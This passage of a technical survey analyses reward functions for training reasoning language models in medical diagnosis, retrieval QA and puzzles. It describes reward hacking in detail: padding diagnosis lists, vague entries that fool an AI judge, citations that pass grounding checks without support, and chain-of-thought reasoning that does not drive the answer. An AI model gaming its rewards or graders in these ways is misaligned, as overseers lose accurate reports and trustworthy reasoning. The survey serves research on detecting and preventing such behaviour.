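Because of this difference, Hua and colleagues vary the temperature by the stage of the diagnosis rather than by training progress. They use 0.8 for cases with only the initial findings and 1.5 for cases that include test results. A model that ranks the true disease first but lists nine others earns a reward of 0.71 at a temperature of 0.8, but only 0.49 at 1.5. Long lists therefore lose less reward early in the diagnosis, when evidence is sparse, and more once the model should commit to an answer. The lower temperature still penalizes poor ordering, and it gives less reward than the higher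 one when the true disease is in second or third place.

### What the temperature changed

Hua and colleagues compared four versions of the reward on 386 test cases. The hit-or-miss version gives 1 if the true disease appears anywhere in the list and 0 otherwise. Candidate-list accuracy is the percentage of cases where the initial list contains the true disease. Other language models judged the matches.

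| Reward | Candidate-list accuracy | Final accuracy | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 62.4 | 31.4 | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2 | 32.5 | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2 | 31.6 | 7.25 |
| 0.8 early, 1.5 late | 64.8 | 38.2 | 7.39 |

With the hit-or-miss reward, the model listed almost the maximum of ten candidates, as expected when extra guesses carried no penalty. The changing temperature removed about two candidates from the average list without lowering the list's accuracy, and raised final accuracy by 6.8 points.

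Hua and colleagues state that the changing temperature did better than every fixed setting. This is true of final accuracy, but a fixed 0.8 gave slightly better candidate lists. That 0.4-point difference is well within sampling error, which is about five points in either direction with 386 cases. The 5.7-point gain in final accuracy over a fixed 0.8 is more credible, although the table appears to compare a single training run of each version.

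The proposed explanation, that the model explores first and commits later, fits only part of the table. A strict late reward improved the final diagnosis only when combined with a lenient early one. A fixed temperature of 1.5, which is strict at both stages, reached only 31.6. The late reward also seems to have affected the early stage. The fixed 0.8 and the changing temperature score initial lists in the same way, yet the lists were 1.27 candidates shorter with the changing temperature. One policy handles both stages, so training it to be brief in the late stage may also have shortened its initial lists.

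Hua and colleagues also wrongly describe the hit-or-miss reward as the limit of their formula when the temperature τ approaches 0. In that limit, a correct candidate earns 1 if it is ranked first and 0 otherwise. At very high temperatures, rank stops mattering, but every hit earns 1/n, which depends on the length of the list, so no temperature reproduces the hit-or-miss reward. The ablation therefore compares two different kinds of reward in its first row, and it doesn't test what happens when only the top candidate counts.

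The trained model has 7 billion parameters and scored highest on candidate lists, with 64.8 per cent against 63.6 for the best 32-billion-parameter models. That lead is well within sampling error, and a human expert who checked 50 of the cases preferred one of the larger models, by 74 per cent to 68. The measure also favours long lists, and the comparison doesn't include the other models' list lengths.

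On the final diagnosis, the 7B model scored 38.2 per cent, while the best 32B model reached 48.9 and a 72B model 45.0. Hua and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of ruling out diseases from test results, which takes more medical knowledge and more careful logic. Training did improve both stages, since a supervised model of the same size reached only 49.6 per cent on lists and 30.1 on final diagnoses. A reward for good candidate lists can evidently help a small model produce them without giving it the knowledge to choose between the candidates.

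### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

Hua and colleagues found two ways in which models exploited the reward. Some models added rare diseases to the list for every case, which occasionally earned a reward because a few training cases did have rare diagnoses. Others wrote descriptions so broad that they matched many diseases, and the judge tended to accept them. Broad descriptions are especially effective for exploiting a reward for short lists, because one entry can cover several diseases.

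The researchers responded with a penalty of 0.3 and two extra checks in the judge's instructions. The judge first checks for diseases that don't exist and for contradictions, such as testicular cancer in the list of a patient with ovarian cancer. It then checks for vagueness, and treats a candidate as too vague if it also matches most of the diagnoses that the original pathologists considered and rejected. Either problem sets the position of the true disease to −1. If the system counts that as a miss, one bad entry lowers the reward for a list of nine with the right disease at the top from 0.71 to −0.3. Long lists become riskier because each added entry can trigger the penalty.

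Only 384 of the 959 training cases come with a list of rejected diagnoses, so in the others the judge checking for vagueness has no wrong diagnoses to compare a candidate with. The ablation also varies only the rank reward, so it doesn't show how much the penalties reduced either behaviour.

The trained model still produces some filler. In one published example, a man with a history of liver cancer has a mass in the floor of his mouth. The model correctly puts liver cancer first, then lists eight more candidates, including "metastatic cancer" and metastatic versions of four diseases already on the list. None of these contradicts the diagnosis, and the formula barely penalizes them. Removing the last four would raise the reward only from 0.714 to 0.715 at the early temperature, because nearly all the penalty for a long list comes from its first few entries.

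GRPO may even reinforce such lists. Suppose only one of four sampled lists contains the true disease, in fifth place out of eight. Its rank reward is about 0.005 at the early temperature, but if all four lists have equal other rewards, its advantage is about 1.73, the same as if the disease were first. The rank reward therefore behaves much like the hit-or-miss reward on hard cases, where hits are rare. This may be why the average list still had more than seven entries.

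### Rewarding distance

In most tasks, there is no true item to look for in the list. A mathematics problem may have several valid methods, and the reference answer doesn't identify them. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, therefore reward the distance between methods. Their system, HDPO, trains a model to outline up to five approaches, select one and then solve the problem with it. Its total reward is

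r = 0.1 [format] + [right] + [right] × w × d + a / k

The conditions in square brackets again equal 1 or 0. The diversity score d is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of outlines, so five outlines score no higher than two unless they differ more on average. The weight w stays at zero for the first 20 training steps and then rises to 0.5 by step 200, following the first quarter of a sine wave. The delay lets the model become reasonably accurate before diversity affects the reward.

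The last term is a reliability reward for choosing a good outline. The system ranks the outlines from most to least confident, using the model's average uncertainty while writing them, and k is the rank of the selected outline. Multiplying by a, the share of right answers in the group, reduces the reward for confidence on problems that the model usually gets wrong. With eight answers per group, the reward for a wrong answer is at most 0.1 + 7/8 = 0.975, which is always less than the reward for a right one.

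HDPO raised a 7B mathematics model's average on nine benchmarks to 61.97, compared with 53.71 for plain GRPO. However, HDPO also trained the model on more than 83,000 worked examples written by a much larger model, so the ablations are a better test of its rewards. On the four benchmarks they cover, the full system averages 64.9. The average falls to 61.0 without the diversity reward, 61.8 without the reliability reward and 63.5 if the diversity weight doesn't rise gradually.

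These scores are pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts is right. Variety between answers raises pass@3, so a policy could score higher without becoming more accurate on a single attempt. Single-attempt accuracy would have been a better test of HDPO's main idea, that comparing methods within one answer helps the model choose a good method.

The rewards also allow filler. Giving the diversity reward only for right answers ensures that the selected outline led to one, but the other outlines need only be different. In one of HDPO's successful examples, an outline carries a warning that it may miss the maximum the problem asks for, and another largely repeats the first. When Cao and colleagues raised the final diversity weight from 0.5 to 0.7, training became unstable, which they attribute to the model favoring diversity over correctness. Training was also unstable at 0.3, so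 the method needs careful tuning.

The reliability reward has its own weakness, because it uses confidence in the wording of an outline as a proxy for the quality of the method. Cao and colleagues estimated quality by having a small model solve problems from each outline, and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.67 with confidence. A model could still learn to write its chosen outline in predictable phrases, which would raise the reward without improving the choice.

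The diversity reward in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures distance even more crudely. Wang, Fan and colleagues trained models on questions about ethics and public opinion, where the right answer may depend on who is answering. Their supervised examples combine the viewpoints of three people with different roles, but the diversity reward averages eight measures of the text, such as the variety of its vocabulary and sentence lengths, none of which measures opinions.

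Even so, the number of distinct opinions per response on a set of global survey questions rose from 1.73 with plain GRPO to 2.07 with the diversity reward. The average response also shrank from about 850 words to 658, so the models did not earn the reward by writing more. But the supervised examples had raised the number of opinions from 1 to 1.91 before any reward for diversity. Average accuracy over six test sets changed little, rising by 1.3 to 1.6 points in three models and falling by 0.2 in the fourth.

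### Rewarding what each hypothesis adds

*DSPO* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares distance with a measure of usefulness in an experiment on emotion recognition. A 3B model lists candidate emotions for an image before choosing one. *DSPO* represents each emotion word by three numbers, for how pleasant, intense and controlled the feeling is, and builds a target from the correct label and a description of the image. It scores each candidate by removing it and checking whether the average of the remaining candidates moves further from the target, which would mean the candidate was useful.

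| Diversity reward | Average accuracy on three image sets |
|---|---|
| None | 61.29 |
| Distance between candidates | 60.34 |
| Closeness of the average to the target | 61.69 |
| Contribution of each candidate | 64.39 |
| Closeness and contribution combined | 65.84 |

The model performed slightly worse with a reward for distance alone than with no diversity reward, while rewarding contribution improved it by about three points. Nearly all the improvement was on the two image sets the model had not trained on. This is the clearest evidence here that a diversity reward needs a reference outside the list, though it comes from one small model and one type of task.

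A candidate's contribution to an average is still an imperfect test of its quality. Suppose the target is 5 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, and the model lists one emotion at 2 and another at 8. Their average is 5, and removing either moves it by 3, so both are rewarded although neither is close to the target. Two candidates at 5 would get no reward, because removing either leaves the average unchanged. DSPO partly compensates by giving less weight to candidates whose probability doesn't fall when the system hides the part of the image cited as evidence.

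DSPO was more accurate with five candidates than with one, three or seven. HDPO also did best overall with a limit of five outlines, whereas HyDRA did best with two hypotheses. The right number probably depends on how many distinct possibilities the input can support, so a reward that increases with the count will encourage filler beyond that number.

A designer can also rule out duplicates by specifying how the hypotheses must disagree. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly work against the rest. After each round, an honest player acting as the investigator uses the record of the game to write two explanations of each other player's behaviour, one assuming that player is honest and one assuming they are not. The investigator then rates how suspicious each player is and names the suspects.

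The two explanations can't be rewordings of each other, since they start from opposite assumptions. But the investigator writes the same eight explanations whether or not the accusation is correct. A model could earn the full reward for completing them while accusing the wrong players, and picking two of the four suspects at random would be right only one time in six. To learn to identify the deceivers, a model would also need a reward that depends on whom it accuses.

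## Can a reward check that reasoning rests on evidence?

A good list of hypotheses is of little use if the model picks one without evidence. Many designers therefore add a reward for evidence grounding. But a reward function can't directly observe whether evidence supports a claim. It compares the reasoning with something else, which a model can learn to match without having support for its claims.

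### The model's own text and annotated cues

The easiest check to run compares the reasoning with other text from the same trajectory. HyDRA's evidence-consistency reward works this way, and a model can pass it by inventing a cue and then citing it accurately. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which trains models that search for documents before answering, has a similar check that uses substring matching to test whether the words of the answer appear in the reasoning. Reasoning that mentions a heart attack, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism would pass whichever of the three the model gave as its answer.

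A reward can compare reasoning with annotated cues from outside the trajectory, as HyDRA's semantic-grounding reward does, but the comparison usually relies on similarity of meaning. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried using embedding similarity to give a model partial credit for ordering medical tests or naming diseases that resembled the right ones. The model learned to order tests that were close in meaning but answered a different diagnostic question, and to settle quickly on wrong diseases in the right organ system. Both habits raised the reward without improving diagnosis. HyDRA's similarity thresholds exclude distant matches but still let near misses through.

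### Retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to answer from, which makes the evidence easier to identify. In *Effective and Transparent RAG*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a system called ARENA on questions that usually require facts from two or more passages. Each question comes with 10 or 20 numbered Wikipedia paragraphs. The model writes the numbers of the paragraphs it relies on, an analysis that combines them, and a short answer.

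The datasets already record which paragraphs support each answer, so a program can compute the whole reward by adding four parts.

| Reward | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | The three parts are present and in order |
| Accuracy | 1 | The answer matches the reference exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles |
| Relevance | 1 or 0.5 | The listed paragraphs match the annotated ones fully (1) or partly (0.5) |
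| Bonus | 10 | The other three rewards are all 1 |

A perfect trajectory earns 13 points, and no other trajectory earns more than 2.5. This gap changes what GRPO reinforces. The next table shows the advantages with and without the bonus for a group of four trajectories, all in the right format.

| Trajectory | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
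| Right answer, right paragraphs | 3 | 1.18 | 13 | 1.72 |
| Right answer, some right paragraphs | 2.5 | 0.51 | 2.5 | −0.44 |
| Wrong answer, right paragraphs | 2 | −0.17 | 2 | −0.54 |
| Wrong answer, wrong paragraphs | 1 | −1.52 | 1 | −0.75 |

The bonus creates a strong incentive to get the list of evidence right, because the update makes a right answer with an incomplete list less likely if another trajectory in the group was perfect. If no trajectory in the group earns the bonus, the reward doesn't prioritize the answer over the evidence, because a right answer with no correct paragraphs scores 2, the same as a wrong answer with all of them.

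Ren and colleagues trained on 25,000 questions and tested on 500 from each of three datasets. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and all the scores are for versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 40.0 | 53.6 | 11.2 |
| GRPO, format and accuracy rewards | 53.4 | 62.0 | 33.2 |
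| ARENA | 62.8 | 66.0 | 40.0 |

ARENA scored 9.4, 4.0 and 6.8 points higher than GRPO with the two basic rewards. With 500 questions, sampling error is about four points in either direction, which makes the 4.0-point gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA doubtful but not the gain on HotpotQA. ARENA still scored 56.8 on HotpotQA when trained without any of its questions, which suggests the improvement isn't confined to the training datasets.

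The relevance reward may not explain ARENA's gains over the basic version, because the two also differ in their output format, bonus and penalty for drifting from the reference model. Ren and colleagues gave ARENA a more stable formula for that penalty. Their ablation restores the old formula, but no version removes only the relevance reward.

ARENA's reward also does not depend on the content of the analysis. One published example is a question about the party of the official who served as secretary of commerce and housing under the 42nd governor of Kansas. Paragraph 6 identifies the governor as Joan Finney. Paragraph 8 describes the official, Bob Knight, as a Republican mayor who served under Finney, a Democrat. The trained model lists both paragraphs and correctly answers "Republican", but its analysis infers that Knight was a Republican from the fact that a Democratic governor appointed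 him. The trajectory would earn all 13 points even though this inference makes no sense. A model could also earn them by picking paragraphs that share words with the question, answering from memory, and writing anything in between.

Other systems check the reasoning itself. In addition to its substring match, *Beyond Correctness* uses a language model to judge whether the reasoning agrees with the retrieved information, and rewards agreement. *FaithRL* (2026) checks each step and changes the advantages instead of adding points. Only steps that the evidence supports get positive updates, and unsupported steps receive most of the penalty. In the Kansas example, a right answer would reinforce the sentences that identify Finney and Knight, but not the inference about Knight's party. A model could still satisfy a check like this by paraphrasing the paragraphs accurately without writing down the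 inference that connects them.

### A reference chain of steps

To check inferences, a reward function needs an example of good ones. *DRT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares each trajectory with a reference solution divided into steps. Its 8-billion-parameter model answers questions about images and text in a compact notation that puts observations in one block and deductions in another. GPT-5.1 both wrote and verified the reference solutions, rejecting any that relied on unsupported assumptions or details not visible in the image.

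During training, a larger language model acts as judge. It counts how many reference steps the trajectory reproduces (matched steps), and how many of those the trajectory reached through invented values or unsupported claims (hallucinated steps). A right answer earns a fixed reward. A wrong answer earns partial credit in proportion to the share of reference steps it matched. The reward function then multiplies either amount by

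1 − λ × (hallucinated steps / matched steps)

where λ sets the size of the discount. A separate bonus rewards useful steps and a limited amount of extra checking, and it too depends on the share of matched steps.

The discount applies only to matched steps, so reasoning that matches no reference step avoids it. If we set the fixed reward to 1 and λ to 0.5, a right answer that matches four reference steps, two of them through invented values, keeps 0.75, while a right answer that matches none keeps the full 1. The second answer gets no bonus, however, and the weights determine whether that loss is larger than the discount. The easier way to pass without being grounded is to write the conclusions that a typical solution would contain, which works if the judge accepts them without detecting that nothing supports them.

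The researchers compared three sets of rewards by average accuracy on five benchmarks. Accuracy was 64.5 per cent with rewards for only format and the right answer, 66.1 per cent when they added the partial credit and the discount, and 67.2 per cent when they also added the bonus. When they started from a model trained on long, free-form reasoning instead of the compact notation, the full set of rewards raised accuracy only from 65.5 to 66.1 per cent. Comparing steps evidently works better when the steps are easy to tell apart.

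Xu and colleagues also found that the step rewards reduced the share of hallucinated steps, whereas training on answers alone did not. GPT-5.1 judged which steps were hallucinated. Since it also wrote the reference steps, its judgements may favour reasoning that resembles its own.

### How new evidence changes the diagnosis

All these checks compare pieces of text. Another approach is to watch what the model does when new evidence arrives. Hsu and colleagues turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. The model is given the initial symptoms and can order one test per turn for up to eight turns, stating its current diagnosis each time. The simulator returns the test result if the case report documents it, and otherwise returns a message that the test is unavailable.

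An obvious reward for ordering tests is their overlap with the documented ones. If A is the set of tests the model ordered and M is the set in the case report, the overlap is

|A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|

or the number of tests in both sets divided by the number in either. A model can score well on this by learning which tests case reports usually contain, and can then ignore the results.

The researchers therefore gated the reward. A test counts only if the next diagnosis is no further from the truth than the one before. They measure distance as the number of links between two diseases in PrimeKG, a network of medical knowledge. If A⁺ is the set of tests that meet this condition, the reward becomes

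|A⁺ ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|

Suppose the case report for our patient with a clot in the lung documents eight tests, and the model orders three of them. Its first hypothesis is pneumonia. After a chest X-ray, it switches to a broken rib, which we'll suppose is further from the truth in the network. It switches to pulmonary embolism after an ultrasound of the leg and keeps that diagnosis after a scan of the lungs. The plain overlap is 3/8, or 0.375. The gated reward is 2/8, or 0.25, because the X-ray doesn't count when the hypothesis moves further from the truth after it.

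The scan counts even though it changed nothing. The researchers chose this rule so that the model wouldn't lose reward for being right early, and wouldn't keep switching diagnoses in search of further progress.

The total reward gives 1 for a right diagnosis, up to 0.4 for tests and up to 0.1 for format, with a small penalty for ordering the same test under different names. A wrong diagnosis can therefore earn at most 0.5, so getting the diagnosis right still matters most. The cap on the test reward also weakens the gate. The case reports document about 5.4 tests each on average. In a case with five, two tests that count already earn 2/5, the maximum, so the model can order a third documented test and move away from the truth without losing any reward.

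Hsu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with each reward and recorded what happened to the leading diagnosis after each test.

| Test reward | Closer to the truth | Unchanged distance | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 34.7% | 50.1% | 15.2% |
| Gated | 35.1% | 60.3% | 4.6% |

The gate cut the share of tests followed by a wrong-way update from 15.2 to 4.6 per cent. Instead of moving away from the truth, the policy mostly stayed at the same distance (the middle column), and it hardly got better at moving closer. This suggests that a policy could pass the check without grounding its reasoning in evidence, by keeping its first diagnosis and ignoring the test results. The researchers regard the large unchanged share as a sign that the model still interprets results poorly.

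Diagnostic accuracy on the MedR-Bench test set was 69 per cent with no test reward, 75 with plain overlap and 77 with the gate. On a harder set of rare diseases, accuracy was 64, 73 and 73 per cent. Rewarding tests clearly helped, but the gate's two-point advantage over plain overlap on MedR-Bench is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points between repeated evaluations of the final model. The researchers added this experiment after peer review, so the reviewers did not assess it.

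The gate also has a conceptual problem, because it measures distance from the true diagnosis rather than how well the model responds to evidence. A leg ultrasound can be normal in a patient whose clot has already travelled to the lung, and a careful doctor would become less confident of an embolism after seeing that result. The gate withholds credit if the model changes its leading diagnosis for that reason, but gives credit if it guesses the right disease after an irrelevant test. A second measure in *MedAction* comes closer to checking the use of evidence. It uses another medical network to calculate how closely the diagnoses the model added or dropped are related to the tests it had just ordered. The researchers used this measure to filter supervised examples and evaluate the trained models, but not as a reward.

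### Correct, consistent or causal

If a grounding reward succeeds, the model writes reasoning that cites real evidence and argues well from it. Readers may take this reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such an account *faithful*, but they use the word for different properties.

Reasoning is correct if its statements are true and its inferences hold. It is consistent if it ends in the answer the model gives. It is causal if the model gave the answer because of the reasoning, so that different reasoning would have led to a different answer.

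Reasoning can have some of these properties without the others. A model might recognise a stock phrase in the patient's record that makes it answer "pulmonary embolism" regardless of what it writes first. If it then writes a flawless comparison of three diseases, that reasoning is correct and consistent but has no effect on the answer. Another model might misread the electrocardiogram, conclude that the patient had a heart attack, and answer accordingly. Its reasoning is consistent and causal but wrong. The earlier experiment on lucky guesses measured only correctness. Grounding rewards are also mostly designed to improve correctness, so they don't show whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

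### Faithfulness before and after reinforcement learning

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. The training set had about 47,000 questions on counting and spatial relations, plus 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. A right answer in the right format earned 1, and the right format alone earned 0.1. At intervals during training, a language model judged consistency, meaning whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the answer. Accuracy rose during training, while consistency generally fell. The judge seems reliable enough for this purpose, since three judges compared on other models all agreed in 89 to 94 per cent of cases.

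They also tested five published models that other groups had trained from the same base model. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an empty remark so that the model had to answer at once. ViGoRL-Spatial became more accurate on all five main benchmarks, by 1.0 to 5.2 points, and Video-R1's accuracy changed by less than a point on each. The written reasoning contributed little to either model's accuracy, although all five models became less certain of their answers without it.

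Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the effect of reasoning more directly. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, made the model answer, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer that it gave after the full text. With T tokens in total, the causal importance of the reasoning is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

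where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 at most. If a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.25 at some point in the reasoning and 0.95 at the end, that point contributes 0.29. If the probability was already 0.90, the point contributes only 0.005. A score near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason.

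Their other measure, sufficiency, tests the reasoning on a second model. They delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to that model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. This test is lenient because, by the printed formula, the second model's two answers need only agree with each other, and both could differ from the answer of the model under study.

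The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

One explanation is that the model didn't need to reason. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. These were about 5 points more accurate on average on tasks where both measures had ended up low, while the reasoning versions were 18 points more accurate on the remaining tasks. Low causal importance was therefore often a sign that the text was superfluous, which is less alarming than a model hiding its real method. Even so, a reader would learn little from the text about how the model solved the puzzle.

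### Rewarding faithfulness itself

Yu and colleagues then added each measure to the outcome reward with a weight of 1. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose, even when only one was rewarded, and accuracy stayed about the same. With these weights, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning scores the same as a right answer with insufficient reasoning, so the reward did not guarantee stable accuracy.

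A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, because the second model would then see the question both times. The researchers checked for this by also deleting paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. They report no similar control for causal importance. A model could raise that score by filling its reasoning with irrelevant text and naming the answer in the last line. The answer would become likely only at the end, so the formula would count all the preceding text as important. The finished reasoning did contain more concrete steps and calculations, so the model probably didn't do this, but a high score can't rule it out.

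*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that can choose not to act, rewarded the policy for depending on its reasoning, measured by disturbing the text and checking whether the behaviour changed. The reward produced no measurable improvement over the base model or over training on accuracy alone. *Why2Speak* suggests that the policy could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content. It also repeated the accuracy training with three random seeds, and the results varied more between those runs than between the different rewards. Small gains in faithfulness from a single run are therefore weak evidence.

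Consistency between reasoning and answers is easier to reward, and Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding it helped keep the two in agreement. But consistency is a questionable goal when the reasoning is bad. In one of their tests, they started the model's reasoning with a false statement about the image. Models that still answered correctly often did so after reasoning that supported the wrong answer. A consistency reward penalizes this, although a right answer is more useful to the user than a wrong one that matches its reasoning. When the researchers combined the reward with training examples that contained misleading text, training risked collapsing into shortcuts, and the model gained little robustness.

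A small amount of supervised training raised both measures more than either reward had. On eight tasks where both had been near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked examples from a stronger model, with the final answers removed. After reinforcement learning on answers alone, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 to at least 0.5. The model apparently lacked a usable way of reasoning about these tasks until the examples gave it one, which the outcome reward could then reinforce.

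### Should anyone grade the reasoning?

Pan and colleagues attribute unfaithful reasoning, overlong answers and misplaced credit all to training that optimizes a proxy for good reasoning. A score for the reasoning text is another such proxy, and some developers think training should avoid it.

They are concerned for people who read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, to find out what the model is doing. Optimising this text can make it less informative. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

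A developer who followed the same rule could not use the rewards for causal importance, sufficiency or consistency, or most of HyDRA's rewards. *MedAction*'s test reward would be acceptable, since it depends only on the tests the model orders and the diagnoses it states. ARENA is a borderline case. Its reward scores the list of paragraphs and the answer, but requires only that an analysis be present. Because the reward ignores the content of the analysis, the faulty inference about Knight's party goes unpunished, but training also puts no direct pressure on what the analysis says.

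The objection to a complete ban is that some tasks require evidence that a person can audit. A doctor can't safely act on a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism without knowing which findings support it and whether they are in the record. If training rewards only the final answer, the model has no incentive to report those findings accurately.

One way to meet both demands is to grade a separate rationale instead of the reasoning. The model would first reason, with no reward depending on what it wrote. It would then write a short rationale for the reader, with a citation for each claim. The grader would see only the rationale and the answer, and could check that the cited findings exist and support the claims.

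A rationale of this kind can be correct and consistent without having led to the answer, since the model writes it after choosing the answer. That may be enough for the doctor, who can look at the ultrasound herself, but a developer who wants to know whether the model has learned a shortcut would still have to read the ungraded reasoning. Grading the rationale could also change that reasoning, because one policy writes both texts. In the diagnosis experiments of Hua and colleagues, a stricter reward late in the process seemed to have a similar effect, shortening the lists that the model wrote at the start. A direct test would train one policy with a graded rationale and another without, and compare how much a reader can learn from their ungraded reasoning.

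## When does an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Adding rewards for hypotheses, citations or well-chosen tests can change which policy scores highest. Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem long before they trained language models, and in 1999 three of them described a kind of added reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

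Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

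The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a small example of a bonus that changes the best policy. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so every round trip gains 1. With no limit on the number of steps, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Deducting 3 for each step away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

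### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, usually as a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Yang and colleagues note that developers commonly set it to 1 for language models because every answer has a finite length.

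The proof adds up the rewards along a trajectory that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. With γ = 1, the sum is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the version with discounting, where U is the trajectory's total discounted reward without shaping and U_Φ is the total with it:

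U_Φ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy has no influence over Φ(s₀), because the starting state comes before its first action. If the final potential Φ(s_N) is zero, all trajectories from the same start lose the same amount. The average reward of every policy therefore falls by the same constant, a result *HarnessMDP* (2026) states for tasks of fixed length. The best policy stays the best, and the others keep their order, which is useful because training rarely reaches the best policy.

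The proof doesn't require the potential to be accurate. A poor potential can slow learning, but it can't change the ranking of policies. The proof does require the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as the task, and the potential to be zero at the end of the episode. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also lists these two conditions.

Grześ shows that shaping can change the best policy when final states have non-zero potential. In his example, an agent can finish in one of two states. The first earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0 and γ is 1, the shaped total is 1,000 for the first state and 110 for the second. Shaping favours the wrong state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the final potential to zero matters a lot for language models, because every complete answer is a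 different final state.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the original reward by a positive number can make a worse policy the best one in some task. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular tasks, such as a bonus for riding towards the goal on a one-way track, which every rider would collect exactly once. But the designer has to know that the track is one-way, whereas potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge.

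### A diagnosis in three steps

For a reasoning model, a natural choice of potential is the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from the text so far. Suppose that chance is 0.2 given only the record of our patient with chest pain, and the model reaches its diagnosis in three steps.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists three causes and argues against a heart attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
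| Connects the swollen calf with a clot in the lung | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Gives the diagnosis | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The added rewards sum to −0.2, the negative of the starting potential. A right diagnosis therefore earns 0.8 in total and a wrong one −0.2, so the difference is still 1. The added reward at the last step is −0.9, so that step earns +0.1 in total for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. The reward for a right answer is small because the case was already nearly solved.

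A detour doesn't increase the total added reward either. If the model first commits to pneumonia, its chance of success might drop to 0.1 before the evidence from the calf raises it to 0.9. The added rewards would be −0.1, +0.8 and −0.9, which again sum to −0.2.

Suppose the designer leaves the potential at its last value instead of setting it to zero at the end. A policy that is right in 60 per cent of cases and always ends at a potential of 0.9 earns 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.3 on average. A policy that is right in 80 per cent of cases but always ends at 0.5 earns 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.1. The reward would favour the first policy because its arguments look more promising, even though the second is right more often.

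### Why the bonus disappears in GRPO

Basic GRPO adds up each trajectory's rewards and compares the total with the group's average. If four diagnoses receive outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and potential-based shaping lowers each total by 0.2, the mean falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and the standard deviation stays the same. The right answer therefore still has an advantage of about 1.73. If all four answers are wrong, each total is −0.2 and the advantages are still zero.

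So in basic GRPO the theorem's guarantee has no practical value. The shaping has no effect on the policy, so it can't mislead it, but it also can't help with the hard cases that made designers want intermediate rewards. The underlying limitation is that all tokens in an answer share one advantage, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem.

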